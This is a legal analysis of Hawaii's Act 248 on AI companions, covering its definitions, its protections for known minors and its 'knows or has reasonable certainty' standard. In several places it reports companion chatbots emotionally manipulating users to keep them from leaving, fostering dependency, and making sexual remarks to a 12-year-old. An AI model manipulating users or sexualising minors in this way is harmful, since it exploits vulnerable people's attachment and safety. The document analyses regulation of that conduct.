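# Protections for minors in Hawaii's AI companion law (Act 248) and its "knows or has reasonable certainty" standard

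## What Act 248 covers and when its protections for minors apply

Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act, which began as Senate Bill 3001 and became Act 248 of 2026, is a consumer-protection law on AI companions, which are chatbots built to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Some of its duties protect every user, while others protect only users under 18. The duties to minors begin only when the operator, the company behind the companion, knows or has reasonable certainty that a particular user is a minor. Until then, a fifteen-year-old user is still a minor under the Act but receives only the protections that adults receive.

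Both chambers passed the bill on final reading on 6 May 2026 and Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July, according to the certified copy of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). It took effect that day, with no grace period. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with AI companion laws, of which only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force by September 2026.

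The Act opens with findings that explain the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislature was worried about systems that simulate emotion or companionship in ways that confuse or harm children, and about design features, such as gamification, that prolong the time children spend chatting. It found that minors had turned to chatbots for emotional support and even for help in a crisis, which the systems were never meant to provide, and that some might mistake the software for a person or a sentient being. The findings also list sexualized content, grooming and the encouragement of self-harm. As a precedent for using consumer law against addictive design, the legislature cited a New Mexico trial in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in March 2026. *New Artificial Intelligence Laws Enacted in Hawaiʻi* (Big Island Video News, 2026) reports that Tia Roberts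 Hartsock, director of the state's Office of Wellness and Resilience, said at the signing that young people with histories of abuse or neglect are probably among the most likely to seek connection from an AI companion, and may be the least equipped to recognize when it is harming them.

### What counts as an AI companion

The Act's findings discuss generative AI chatbots in general, but its duties apply only to AI companions. The Act defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things: remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalize the exchange and keep it going, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and sustaining a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The definition joins these with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them is not an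 AI companion, and its operator has no duties under the Act to adults or minors.

This definition entered the bill at the end of April, when a conference committee, the group of senators and representatives who settle differences between the two chambers' versions, replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" throughout. The earlier House draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) covered any software open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", which fairly describes every popular chatbot. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Report* (2026) lists the change but gives no reason for it. The Hawaiʻi House Democrats' press release on final passage, *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1*, still described a law on "conversational artificial intelligence services".

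The new wording follows, almost word for word, the definition in New York's earlier companion law (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) sorts the twelve state laws by breadth and puts Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any public service that mainly simulates conversation, at the broad end. The new definition moved Hawaii from that end to the narrow end, with Georgia, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island. But the committee did not change the knowledge standard for the user's age, which Hawaii still shares with the four states at the broad end.

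A dedicated companion app can easily meet every element of the Act's definition. For example, its character might greet the user by name, recall last week's quarrel with a sister, ask unprompted whether the user still feels low about it, and continue that conversation for months. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) described companion apps in nearly the same terms, as digital friends and romantic partners that remember past chats and ask emotional questions unprompted. But because the definition joins its elements with "and," an operator that removed only the unprompted questions would have a serious argument that the Act no longer applied.

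A general chatbot with memory, the sort people use for recipes, code and tax questions, meets the memory element. If a user talks to it every night about a divorce, there is also a continuing dialogue on personal matters, though one can argue about whether the system sustains that dialogue or merely answers. It is harder to decide whether the chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions. Eichen and Leong expect this element to limit the law's scope more than the others, because a chatbot that never raises feelings on its own initiative may fall outside it. But a chatbot might end a reply by asking the user how she feels about the divorce now. If "unprompted" means that the system has to start the exchange, for instance with a morning check-in message, this question doesn't count. If it means only that the user did not request the question, it does count, and a general chatbot can easily produce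 such questions.

Lawyers have read the same words both broadly and narrowly. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a law firm's note on the New York statute, calls the definition broad and takes it to include chatbots that merely act as companions. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lends this some support by classing New York's definition as one based on how a system behaves rather than how its maker intends or markets it. But the phrase "designed to simulate" comes before the three features and governs them, which favors the narrower reading. Hawaii's drafting history also favors it, because the legislature removed wording that plainly covered general chatbots. The narrower reading is therefore the better one for Hawaii, and an ordinary general chatbot probably falls outside the Act. A product update that adds proactive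 emotional check-ins, or a romantic persona with a long memory, would move the chatbot closer to the definition and could bring it within the Act.

Act 248 does not exempt products that meet its definition on the basis of their purpose. New York excludes customer-service bots, internal business tools and systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The enacted Hawaii text contains no such list, so Tobey and colleagues are right to call Hawaii the exception, although Eichen and Leong write that each of the twelve laws exempts a handful of uses. It is unclear how much this matters. Manatt thinks the tools New York excludes clearly fail the definition anyway, in which case leaving out the list makes little difference. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that some of the year's state laws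 contain language exempting most of the popular chatbots. On the narrow reading, Hawaii's definition has much the same effect without an exemption.

A homework tutor is even further from the law's definition. Its dialogue is about algebra, and asking whether a pupil wants another example is not an emotional question. This holds even though the tutor may well remember which equations the pupil got wrong, and the legislature named educational tools among the places where children encounter generative AI. The answer is less clear if the tutor is a cartoon animal that asks a child every afternoon whether school was lonely and follows up on what she told it about her friends. Several other states exclude narrowly tailored educational tools, but in Hawaii the operator of the cartoon tutor would have to argue that it never designed the animal to simulate a relationship.

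### Operators, users and minors

An operator is a person who "develops and makes available an AI companion to the public". App stores and search engines do not become operators merely by providing access. The House version read "develops *or* makes available". If a toy company licenses a finished companion from a software firm and offers it to families under its own brand, the toy company makes the companion available but did not develop it. The software firm developed it but, on one view, made it available only to the toy company. The enacted wording may therefore cover neither company, though the House wording would have covered both.

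The legislature probably did not intend this. The conference committee's detailed list of amendments does not mention the definition of operator, so the committee presumably counted the change among the "technical, nonsubstantive amendments" at the end of the list. The state could cite that to support a broad reading. A company in the gap would answer that "and" should be read literally. Eichen and Leong summarize the twelve laws as holding whoever makes the bot available to users responsible for compliance, which fits the Hawaii draft better than the Act.

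Many companion apps run on a language model that another company built. Under the Act, the model's developer is not liable when a third party uses the model to build a companion that breaks the rules; the third party is. If the developer builds its own companion and offers it to the public, the exemption does not apply, and the developer is treated as an operator.

The Act defines a user as someone who "has or generates an account or profile", so it is unclear whether it covers a guest who chats without either. A minor is anyone under 18, with no separate tier for younger children. The extra protections apply to an individual user, not to the product as a whole, and only when the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Georgia and Washington, by contrast, also apply their rules for minors to any chatbot directed at minors, whatever the user's age.

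### What every user gets

Operators owe some duties to all users. If a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human, the operator must give clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial intelligence. The operator must have a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a hotline, text line or similar service. It must also use evidence-based methods to measure the risk, which Eichen and Leong think rules out simple keyword filters. It may not cause or program the companion to present itself as a provider of professional mental or behavioral health care. When a user is seeking or receiving crisis help, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from passing as human. It must take similar measures to prevent outputs that encourage the user to seriously injure someone else.

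None of these requirements depends on age, so they all apply to a minor whom the operator has not identified as one. The knowledge standard therefore makes little difference for the gravest harm in the findings, because a suicidal fourteen-year-old who signed up as an adult should still get the referral.

The Act's limits on sexual content, reward schemes and a companion's attempts to keep someone from leaving apply only when the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor. The same is true of its requirements for regular AI notices and screen-time tools. The general notice owed to all users is also weaker for children than it looks, because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and the Act makes no adjustment for age. For example, a ten-year-old might sincerely think her companion is a girl in another town when any adult would immediately realize it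 isn't. Unless a court reads "reasonable person" to mean a reasonable child, the operator owes her no notice until it knows, or is reasonably certain, that she is a minor.

### Knowledge standards and age assurance

A knowledge standard is a legal rule on how much a company must know before a duty applies to it. Laws that protect children online often need one, because the user knows her age and the company usually does not. Suppose a 15-year-old girl opens a companion account with a birth date that makes her 22, then spends a month talking about her tenth-grade classes. Under an actual knowledge rule, the operator must give her a minor's protections only if it actually knows that she is under 18. A constructive knowledge rule also treats the operator as knowing what it had reason to know or should have known, so her talk of tenth grade may be enough even if nobody at the company concluded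 that she was a minor. A legislature could also omit the knowledge requirement and base the duty on the user's real age. The operator would then have to find out every user's age or treat every user as a minor.

According to Eichen and Leong, California and Washington use an actual knowledge standard, while Connecticut, Georgia and Oregon use forms of constructive knowledge. Hawaii's Act 248 instead uses "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" for the AI notice to minors and "knows or has reasonable certainty" for the remaining duties. The Act defines "minor", "operator" and "user" but not "reasonable certainty".

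What an operator knows about a user's age depends on how it found out. The methods are collectively called age assurance. 5Rights Foundation's *ISO/IEC 27566-1* explains that the international standard uses this term for a range of approaches, including verification, estimation and inference. The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box and the operator accepts the answer without checking it. Age estimation infers a probable age or age band from a face, behavior, account data or writing style, and the result can be too high or too low. (The standard lists inference separately, but the distinction matters little for Act 248.) Age verification confirms age against a reliable source such as an identity document. An operator may also receive an age signal, which is an age or age band that an app store, operating system or other service passes along.

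Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance* complains that people often say "age verification" when they mean any of these. That usage would be misleading in Hawaii, because the legislature said it objected to the compulsory collection of data such as identity documents, not to age assurance as such. The Act neither requires nor forbids any method. An operator may well hold a declared birth date, an estimate and an app-store signal for the same user, and the three may disagree.

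## What an operator must do for a user it knows is a minor

If a fifteen-year-old gives her real birth date when she signs up, the operator knows she is a minor. It then owes her everything it owes an adult, plus five duties that the Act reserves for known minors. These cover AI notices, rewards, attempts to keep her from leaving, sexual output and screen-time tools. The Act does not require the operator to turn her away. The state Department of Education told two Senate committees in February 2026 that it strongly supported keeping students under 18 off companion-style systems, but the bill never required that.

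The duties differ in strictness, so an operator that honestly did its best to comply may still have violated some of them. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), introduced on 23 January, went through two Senate drafts and three House drafts before the conference committee wrote the version that became law. Legislators added some of the broadest protections for minors in one draft and removed them in a later one.

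### The AI notice and the break reminder

The operator can either keep a visible disclaimer on the screen throughout or give notice at the start of each session and at least once an hour while the interaction continues. The hourly message must remind the user to take a break and tell her that she is not talking with a human. The Act makes this duty absolute, regardless of what the operator intended, how hard it tried, or whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. The ten-year-old who thinks her companion is a girl in another town must therefore get this notice as soon as the operator knows her age.

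Because the options are alternatives, an operator that keeps a disclaimer on the screen never has to send a break reminder. The conference committee's report describes the change as a requirement to make disclosures at least once per hour and does not mention the alternative. A company that earns money from long sessions has an obvious reason to prefer the on-screen disclaimer, because it does not interrupt users, while an hourly prompt to stop might make some of them stop. A talking toy without a screen cannot show a visible disclaimer, so its operator would have to use the spoken notice and the hourly reminder.

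The Act defines neither "session" nor "continuous", and an operator that chooses reminders could exploit this. Suppose the fifteen-year-old chats from seven until midnight but puts her phone down every forty minutes. If each return starts a new session, she gets a new notice each time. If the operator treats the evening as one session but restarts the one-hour count after every pause, she gets only the notice at seven. That reading defeats the purpose of the reminder, and a court would probably reject it.

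A harder case is a companion that contradicts its own disclaimer, for example by telling a minor that the permanent AI label on the screen is there for the lawyers and that the character is really a student in Hilo. Outside a crisis, the Act does not directly forbid the companion from claiming to be human. The state would have to argue that a disclosure is no longer clear once the companion has denied it. That argument seems right, but it relies on the word "clearly" rather than on a rule against lying. Earlier drafts addressed such claims directly. The introduced bill required reasonable measures against explicit claims to be sentient or human, and the second House draft required them against representations that would lead a minor to believe either, unless a clear disclosure accompanied the representation.

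The hourly interval was in the bill from the start. In February Google asked the Senate committees to change it to three hours, to match California and New York and avoid an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws. The first Senate draft adopted three hours. The committees' report on that draft gives parity with other states as one reason for the amendments as a whole and does not attribute this one to Google. In mid-March the State Health Planning and Development Agency still praised the bill's "hourly reminders", although the interval was then three hours. The conference committee restored the hourly interval at the end of April without giving a reason.

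The introduced bill also required operators to warn every user that the service might not be suitable for minors. Google asked the committees to delete that warning, calling it unclear, and the first Senate draft left it out.

It is uncertain how much a notice helps. The State Council on Mental Health, an advisory body, supported the bill partly because of its disclosures, but its members recognized that a young person may at first understand that she is talking to a chatbot, and that this may matter less to her as her suicidal thoughts worsen. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the advocacy group Young People's Alliance, told a House committee that people harmed by companions consistently say the disclosure helped them understand that the chatbot was not sentient, but that it still felt like a partner. He also thought users could easily ignore disclosures. This testimony is based on experience and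 professional judgment, not a trial, and it concerns the statement that the companion is AI. A prompt to take a break, if it works, does so by giving the user a moment to stop. But if Tobin and the council are right, a permanent label will correct a child's mistake about what she is talking to but do little about her attachment to it.

### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

An operator may not give a known minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage increased engagement. Unpredictable rewards give users a reason to keep checking, as slot machines do. The ban does not cover rewards given at predictable intervals or without that intent, but it has no exception for operators that took reasonable care.

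Suppose an app gives the fifteen-year-old one coin for each day she chats and resets her streak to zero if she misses a day. The Act permits this even if the streak brings her back every night for a year, because she knows when the next coin will come. If the companion instead gives her virtual gifts on random days, the operator breaks the rule, but only if it intended the gifts to increase her use, and it could argue that it only wanted to please her.

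A daily mystery box falls between these cases. She can open it at six every evening, and it contains either one coin or a thousand, so only the prize is unpredictable. Since the Act restricts only the interval, the operator has the better argument on the wording, even though the box exploits uncertainty just as the random gift does.

The meaning of "similar rewards" is also unclear. A badge or a new outfit for the character is surely similar to points, but unexpected affection probably isn't. Tobin gave the legislature examples of what the bill then allowed. In one, a companion tells a user that it has made her something special, which she can see only if she keeps talking. If the language model generated that line without anyone at the company designing it, the state would have difficulty proving either a reward or an intent.

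This clause hardly changed between January and July. In April, the second and third House drafts also contained a broader rule, which required reasonable measures against manipulative techniques designed to prolong interaction, including techniques that create "artificial rewards". That rule might have covered the daily streak because it did not depend on unpredictable timing, but the conference committee deleted it.

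The legislature kept the intent requirement in the reward clause, although it removed a similar one from the rule against posing as a mental health provider. In April, the state's Office of Consumer Protection asked a House committee to strike the words "knowingly or intentionally" from that rule. The office said that Hawaii's law on unfair or deceptive practices requires no proof of intent and that the extra words would make enforcement harder. The committee deleted them, according to its report. The same reasoning applies to the reward clause, but the office did not raise it there.

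### Outputs that discourage leaving

The operator may not allow the companion to "generate outputs to discourage disengagement with the AI companion". If the fifteen-year-old types that she is going to bed and the companion replies, "Don't go, I'll be lonely," that reply clearly violates the rule.

Replies of this kind are common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six of the most downloaded companion apps. More than a third of the replies used some tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making her feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, ignoring the goodbye or describing the character as physically holding her back. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative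 farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The experiments show that the legislature addressed a real problem, but because they tested only adults, they do not show how large the effect would be on a fifteen-year-old.

Some replies are harder to classify because "to discourage" can refer to either an output's purpose or its effect. "Before you go, did you ever hear back from your sister?" is ordinary warmth, but it is also an effective way to keep a user talking. If the Act requires a purpose, the state would presumably have to show that the operator trained or instructed the companion to keep users talking, because a court can hardly inquire into a language model's purposes. A more workable test is whether the message's evident function is to keep the user there. Under that test, "Don't go"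 is prohibited regardless of why the companion produced it. Whether the question about the sister is prohibited would depend on context, especially on whether the companion produces such a question nearly every time the user tries to leave.

The clause is also stricter than the Act's rule on sexual output, such as explicit images. That rule tells operators to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" the output, while this clause tells them not to allow it. Courts usually assume that a legislature intends such a difference in wording to matter. An operator that tested its companion thoroughly and filtered its goodbyes may therefore have broken the law if one reply saying it will be lonely got through. The operator's best defense is that it did not "allow" a reply it had tried in good faith to stop. Aidgentic, a small company that builds on other firms' models, opposed the introduced bill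 because an operator cannot guarantee what the underlying model will generate. That is a fair objection to this clause, though not a strong one to a duty of reasonable measures.

The clause also has no exception for safety. Suppose the girl has been talking about killing herself and then says goodbye. A good reply might urge her to stay in the chat until she has reached a crisis line, which literally discourages disengagement. The second and third House drafts had a proviso protecting safety-oriented responses, generic politeness and neutral assistance. The conference committee deleted it in the same draft that added the ban on discouraging disengagement. An operator can reduce the risk by having the companion give the hotline number at once and not ask her to stay. The state seems unlikely to sue over a reply that does ask her to stay, but the Act should have kept the exception.

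Washington's law, whose text Tobin offered to the House as a model, is more detailed. It requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, including simulated loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user signals that she wants to end a conversation, cut down her use or delete her account. It also covers reminders to come back for companionship. Hawaii's clause probably covers messages that make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye or plead with her not to delete her account, and it lacks the qualifier "reasonable measures". Whether it covers a notification the next afternoon asking where she has been is less clear. She has already disengaged, so the operator can argue that the message invites her back rather than discouraging her from leaving.

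### Sexual images and statements

The Act requires an operator to take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct, "direct statements that the user should engage in sexually explicit conduct", or statements that sexually objectify the user. The Act does not list the measures that count as reasonable, but an operator with sensible filters and regular testing has probably complied even if some of this output gets through.

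The Act takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from section 2256 of title 18 of the United States Code, which defines terms for federal crimes of child sexual exploitation. The definition covers only sexual intercourse and certain other sexual acts, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and the lascivious display of the genital area. It includes simulated acts as well as real ones, which matters when software has generated the picture. Kissing and flirtation are not covered, and nudity alone is not enough. Congress wrote the definition with images in mind, but Hawaii also uses it for statements that urge the user to do something.

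These rules do not cover all written sexual role-play. Suppose a companion narrates a sexual scene between invented characters to a user the operator knows is fifteen. The text is not visual material. If the companion never tells her to do anything, it has made no direct statement that she should engage in the conduct. If it never mentions her body or looks, it has not sexually objectified her as the Act defines the term. An operator could knowingly permit this without violating any of the three provisions, although the Act leaves other laws on sexual material for minors in force. The gap is narrower in practice because role-play usually casts the user as one of the characters. The state could argue that a sexual remark about her character's body is a remark about hers, and that an instruction to her character is an instruction to her, but it would have to win those arguments.

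The rule against objectifying statements is easier to apply to a case that William Caron, a member of the public, described to a Senate committee. He said that within minutes a chatbot persona began making suggestive remarks about a 12-year-old Hawaii girl's attractiveness. Such remarks meet the Act's entire definition of sexual objectification, "sexual comments directed at the user's body or appearance". The operator would still avoid liability if it had taken reasonable measures or did not know her age.

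The introduced bill did not contain that definition. The Department of the Attorney General warned in February that "sexually objectify" might be too vague without one and suggested wording almost identical to that in the first Senate draft and the Act. The department worried less about the other two provisions. It explained that a law regulating speech because of its content is presumptively unconstitutional, but that states have more power to protect minors from sexually explicit material. It cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law under intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than courts usually apply to restrictions on content. The three provisions changed little in later drafts.

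### Screen-time and account tools

The operator must make tools available for minors "and their parents and guardians" to manage the minor's screen time and account settings. The Act does not require the operator to turn on any limit by default, tell parents about the tools, or check that someone who claims to be a parent is one. It also does not give parents access to the conversations.

Suppose the fifteen-year-old can turn off her app's daily timer, and a parent can manage the timer only if she sends an invitation from her account. Her mother doesn't know the account exists. The operator will argue that it has made the tools available to both of them. The state will answer that a tool isn't available to a parent if the child decides whether the parent may use it, which is the better reading because otherwise the Act's mention of parents would add almost nothing. But the Act sets no minimum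 standard for the tools, so even a parent who gets access might find only a timer and a notification switch.

The introduced bill gave the tools to parents of children under sixteen, and to parents of older teenagers "as appropriate based on relevant risks". The first Senate draft dropped the age line but kept the reference to risk for all parents. That wording lasted until the conference committee, and the Act contains neither the age line nor the reference to risk. The parents of a seventeen-year-old now have the same claim to the tools as the parents of a seven-year-old, and the Act does not expressly allow an operator to withhold them when a parent's control might put the teenager at risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill, had objected to treating all minors alike and wanted the law to cover only children under 13.

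The conference committee also changed the scope of the parental tools from privacy and account settings in the earlier drafts to screen time and account settings in the Act. Google had proposed nearly the same wording to the House on 1 April, in testimony marked late. The conference report does not explain where the new wording came from. In the report, the committee also describes a duty to make the tools available "automatically", a word that does not appear in the Act. A court may consult a committee report when a statute is ambiguous, so the state could cite that word against an operator that makes its parental tools available only through an invitation.

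### Romance and emotional dependency

Even when an operator knows a user is fifteen, the Act does not prohibit its AI companion from telling her that it loves her, calling itself her boyfriend, or assuring her that nobody will ever understand her as it does. Drafts of the bill twice included language meant to prevent this.

The introduced bill required operators to take reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to think the service was human, including statements that "simulate emotional dependence" or simulate "romantic or sexual innuendos." In February the Attorney General's department objected that the rule might restrict speech because of its content, contrary to the First Amendment. It also objected that the rule's key terms were undefined, so nobody could tell which statements it covered and officials might enforce it arbitrarily. The department recommended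 replacing the whole rule with a narrower one against passing as human while a user seeks crisis help. The first Senate draft deleted the original rule and added the narrower one, which remains in the Act as a duty to all users. The committees explained the changes in their report, citing the constitutional concern and the need to remove vague provisions.

The objection has some force. A companion that says "I missed you" might be simulating dependence or just being polite, and the introduced bill gave an operator no way to tell which. But a subject can still be regulated even if one rule about it is too vague. Tobin argued to the House in March that disclosures were not enough and that the bill should restrict the design features that make children dependent. He recommended the list in House Bill 1782, a companion bill that his group considered stronger.

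The second House draft, at the end of March, contained that list almost word for word. It required an operator that knew a user was a minor to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques intended to foster emotional dependency, and against representations that the service could have a romantic or sexual relationship with the user. The draft also covered pressure to keep interacting and "simulated exclusivity", such as a companion telling a child that it talks this way only to her. Tobin later told another House committee that his group had secured these amendments. The committee report on the draft says only that the draft expanded the "dangerous actions" that operators must try to prevent.

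The Attorney General's department did not repeat its free-speech objection to the new list. In the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), it described a strong government interest in protecting minors from manipulative design. It asked the House to delete one clause as redundant and to define four terms:

- "Emotional attachment" would mean a sustained bond that develops through repeated interaction.
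- "Emotional dependency" would mean a pattern of interaction in which a minor develops an "excessive emotional reliance" on the service.
- "Romantic relationship" would mean interactions in which the service represents or simulates a relationship based on emotional and physical attraction that could lead to long-term intimacy.
- "Sexual relationship" would mean interactions in which the service represents or simulates physical attraction, desire and sexual contact, with or without an emotional connection.

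The third House draft deleted the clause and added the definitions. These helped with romance, since a companion that calls itself a girl's boyfriend plainly simulates a romantic relationship, and an operator could test for that. They helped less with dependency, because the definition relies on the word "excessive" without providing a measure of it. Tobin objected that the rule covered only techniques "intended" or "designed" to foster dependency, when a companion that constantly flatters a child because its maker wanted it to be helpful can make her just as dependent. He wanted the rule to cover techniques that would reasonably have that effect. His version would have been harder for operators to evade, but it would also have made it harder for them to know in advance whether they were complying.

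The conference committee removed the list, the proviso and all four definitions, and gave no reason in its report. It kept only the rule against direct statements urging sexual conduct, which had been part of the same list in the House drafts. The committee also switched to AI companions in that draft, which would have made a ban on fostering attachment awkward because these systems are designed to simulate a sustained relationship. If attachment is a sustained bond that develops through repeated interaction, a companion that works as designed will tend to produce it, and a strict ban would come close to excluding minors from the product. The legislature could have kept the ban on simulated romance without this difficulty, because a companion can act as a friend without posing as a romantic partner.

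Google had asked the House on 1 April to delete the part of the bill that contained the list. The same testimony praised the bill for requiring reasonable measures against romantic or sentient personas for minors, although that requirement was in the part Google wanted to delete. The conference committee removed the list, and the tools clause in its draft resembles Google's proposal. But the committee kept the rule against urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct, which Google's deletion would also have removed. It also restored the hourly reminder that Google had opposed and added the ban on discouraging users from leaving. The committee's report does not connect any of these decisions to Google or to anyone else.

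The ban on discouraging disengagement is what remains of the effort to limit emotional manipulation, and it may face the Attorney General's original objection. Whether a goodbye message is lawful depends on what it says, so an operator could call the ban a content-based restriction on speech. The state could reply that it is regulating a technique for keeping customers, as it might regulate a subscription that is impossible to cancel, and that its interest is strongest when the customers are children. The state's case is better here than it was for "simulated emotional dependence", because an attempt to leave is much easier to identify than a feeling. The Act is severable, so a court could strike down this clause and leave the other duties in place.

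### Minors' data, advertising and profiling

For about a month, the bill also restricted how operators could handle what minors told their AI companions. The first Senate draft required operators to collect and keep only the data about minors that they reasonably needed to run the service and keep it safe, and to protect sensitive data more carefully. It prohibited operators from profiling minors for "engagement optimization or behavioral manipulation" or using their data for targeted advertising. In February, the state's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs had asked for a limit on data collection.

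The Act's engagement rules cover what the companion gives or says to a minor. The ban on profiling would have gone further by covering the analysis behind it, such as a model that learns a girl is loneliest at eleven at night and times the companion's messages accordingly. Act 248 permits that analysis as long as the resulting messages do not discourage her from leaving or deliver rewards unpredictably.

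In early March, Google responded to the advertising ban by proposing a definition of targeted advertising that covered only advertisements based on a user's activity across other companies' websites and apps. It excluded advertisements based on activity within the operator's own services or on the current session. A companion's operator learns most of what it knows about a child from her conversations with the companion, and this definition would have let it use those conversations to choose her advertisements. The second Senate draft did not include Google's definition.

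Industry groups objected to the data rules. Testifying for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* that advertising pays for free services and that nobody had shown that it caused the harms the bill addressed. She also noted that the draft treated any data revealing an emotional state as sensitive. A user who sounds frustrated or excited in a chat would produce such data, so operators would have to treat every conversation as sensitive. This was a reasonable criticism of the definition, though the legislature might well have wanted that result for a product that invites children to confide in it. TechNet, an association of technology executives, argued that data use and product design belonged in a general privacy law. Hawaii has no such law, as Bos noted, so waiting for one meant leaving these children without the protection.

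On 6 March, the second Senate draft extended the bill's requirements on personal data from minors to every user, as the Office of Consumer Protection had asked. That draft would have protected a minor's conversations from advertisers whether or not the operator knew the user's age. A House committee then removed the requirements in the first House draft. Its report, dated 20 March, gives no reason for the removal, and no later draft restored them.

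## What "knows or has reasonable certainty" means

The Act words this standard in two slightly different ways. Subsection (b) requires an AI notice if the operator "has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that a user is a ...". The duties in subsection (d), on rewards, goodbyes, sexual output and screen-time tools, apply when the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. The Act defines nine terms, including "minor" and "user", but not "actual knowledge", "knows" or "reasonable certainty".

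A lawyer could argue from this difference that the plain "knows" in (d) is wider and covers an operator that merely should have known, since lawyers often put "actual" before "knowledge" to rule out constructive knowledge. Oddly, the operator would then have to stop its companion from pleading with a girl to stay on less knowledge than would require it to tell her that the companion was software, although the notice is the easier duty. This reading would also make "or has reasonable certainty" redundant in (d), because an operator that is reasonably certain of a user's age is always one that should have known it.

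Colorado's drafters seem to have treated the two wordings as equivalent. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it on 20 April, defined a minor user as one "who an operator has reasonable certainty or actual knowledge is a minor". It then imposed its duties where the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Both tests applied to the same user at the same moment, which makes most sense if the drafters saw no difference between them. Another state's draft doesn't bind a Hawaii court, but nothing in Act 248 points the other way, so the difference is probably an accident of drafting.

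### Belief, evidence or probability

"Reasonable certainty" could mean that the operator actually believed the user was a minor, that its evidence would lead a reasonable operator to believe so, or that the user was very likely a minor. Suppose a company's filter flags a conversation in which a user complains that his parents grounded him for failing a seventh-grade science test. A moderator skims it, finds no rule violation and closes the file without thinking about the user's age.

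If "reasonable certainty" requires actual belief, the company does not have it, because nobody there was certain of anything. The grammar supports this reading. The operator must *have* the certainty, just as it must have actual knowledge, and in everyday English having certainty means being sure. The phrase also appears next to "knows", and courts often interpret an unclear term by the words around it. But on this reading, the word "reasonable" can only exclude an operator that is sure for no good reason, and it is hard to see why a legislature worried about children would have cared about that.

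If the standard depends on the evidence, a court would ask what a reasonable operator would have concluded from the conversation the moderator saw. The answer may well be that the user was twelve or thirteen. This reading uses "reasonable" as legal writing usually does, to replace a person's own view with that of a sensible outsider. The verb "has" need not mean that the operator actually reached that conclusion, since lawyers say that someone "has notice" of a fact she never thought about. A better objection is that the legislature didn't use the familiar phrases for this idea, such as "reason to believe" and "reasonably should have known", which other states put in their companion laws. But those phrases also set a lower bar, so Hawaii's choice is consistent with wanting the outsider's view and a stronger conclusion.

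The case for probability starts from ordinary usage. People who call something reasonably certain usually mean that it is very likely, and an operator can seldom do better than that with a user it has never met. Colorado's April draft supports this too, because operators there would have reached reasonable certainty by estimating ages, and an estimate yields only a probability. On the other hand, the Act gives no figure, and a legislature that wants one can supply it. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1287* (2025), a social media bill, called for methods that identify minors with "an accuracy rate of at least ninety-five percent". (Even that figure describes how often a method is right across many users, not how sure a company can be about one of them.)

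Probability alone can't determine whether an operator has reasonable certainty, because it depends on the information used to estimate it. The chance that the user with the science test is a minor might be one in ten given only an email address, but nine in ten given the conversation. The Act refers to the operator's certainty, so the estimate has to be based on the operator's information. That leaves the question of how high the probability must be, which also arises if the standard depends on evidence.

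The most defensible reading therefore combines the two, so that an operator has reasonable certainty when the information it holds would leave a reasonable operator with no serious doubt that the user is under 18. The Act's purpose supports this reading, as does the Hawaii courts' practice of reading the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices broadly because it is a remedial law. Requiring the operator to actually believe that the user is under 18 is still a serious alternative. An operator facing penalties will argue that it should not be penalized for failing to draw an inference, and that courts should narrowly read a law that restricts what a chatbot may say, to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment.

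### What the phrase adds, and whether it requires an investigation

On the combined reading, "reasonable certainty" clearly adds to actual knowledge, because it covers a company whose moderator never thought about age. Even if only belief counts, the phrase still adds a little. A company that has only chat logs can always argue that it doesn't *know* a user's age, since it has seen no document and the user might be making everything up. Because the standard includes "reasonable certainty", a company that was in fact sure can't rely on that argument.

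Unlike "knows," "has reasonable certainty" also covers mistakes. An operator can be reasonably certain that a nineteen-year-old is seventeen, and the wording makes its duties depend on that certainty. An adult who has told her AI companion for months that she is a high school junior may therefore be entitled, on a literal reading, to a minor's protections. The state is unlikely to sue on her behalf. This reading is more useful to the operator, which can cite the Act if she complains that her companion has become more restrained.

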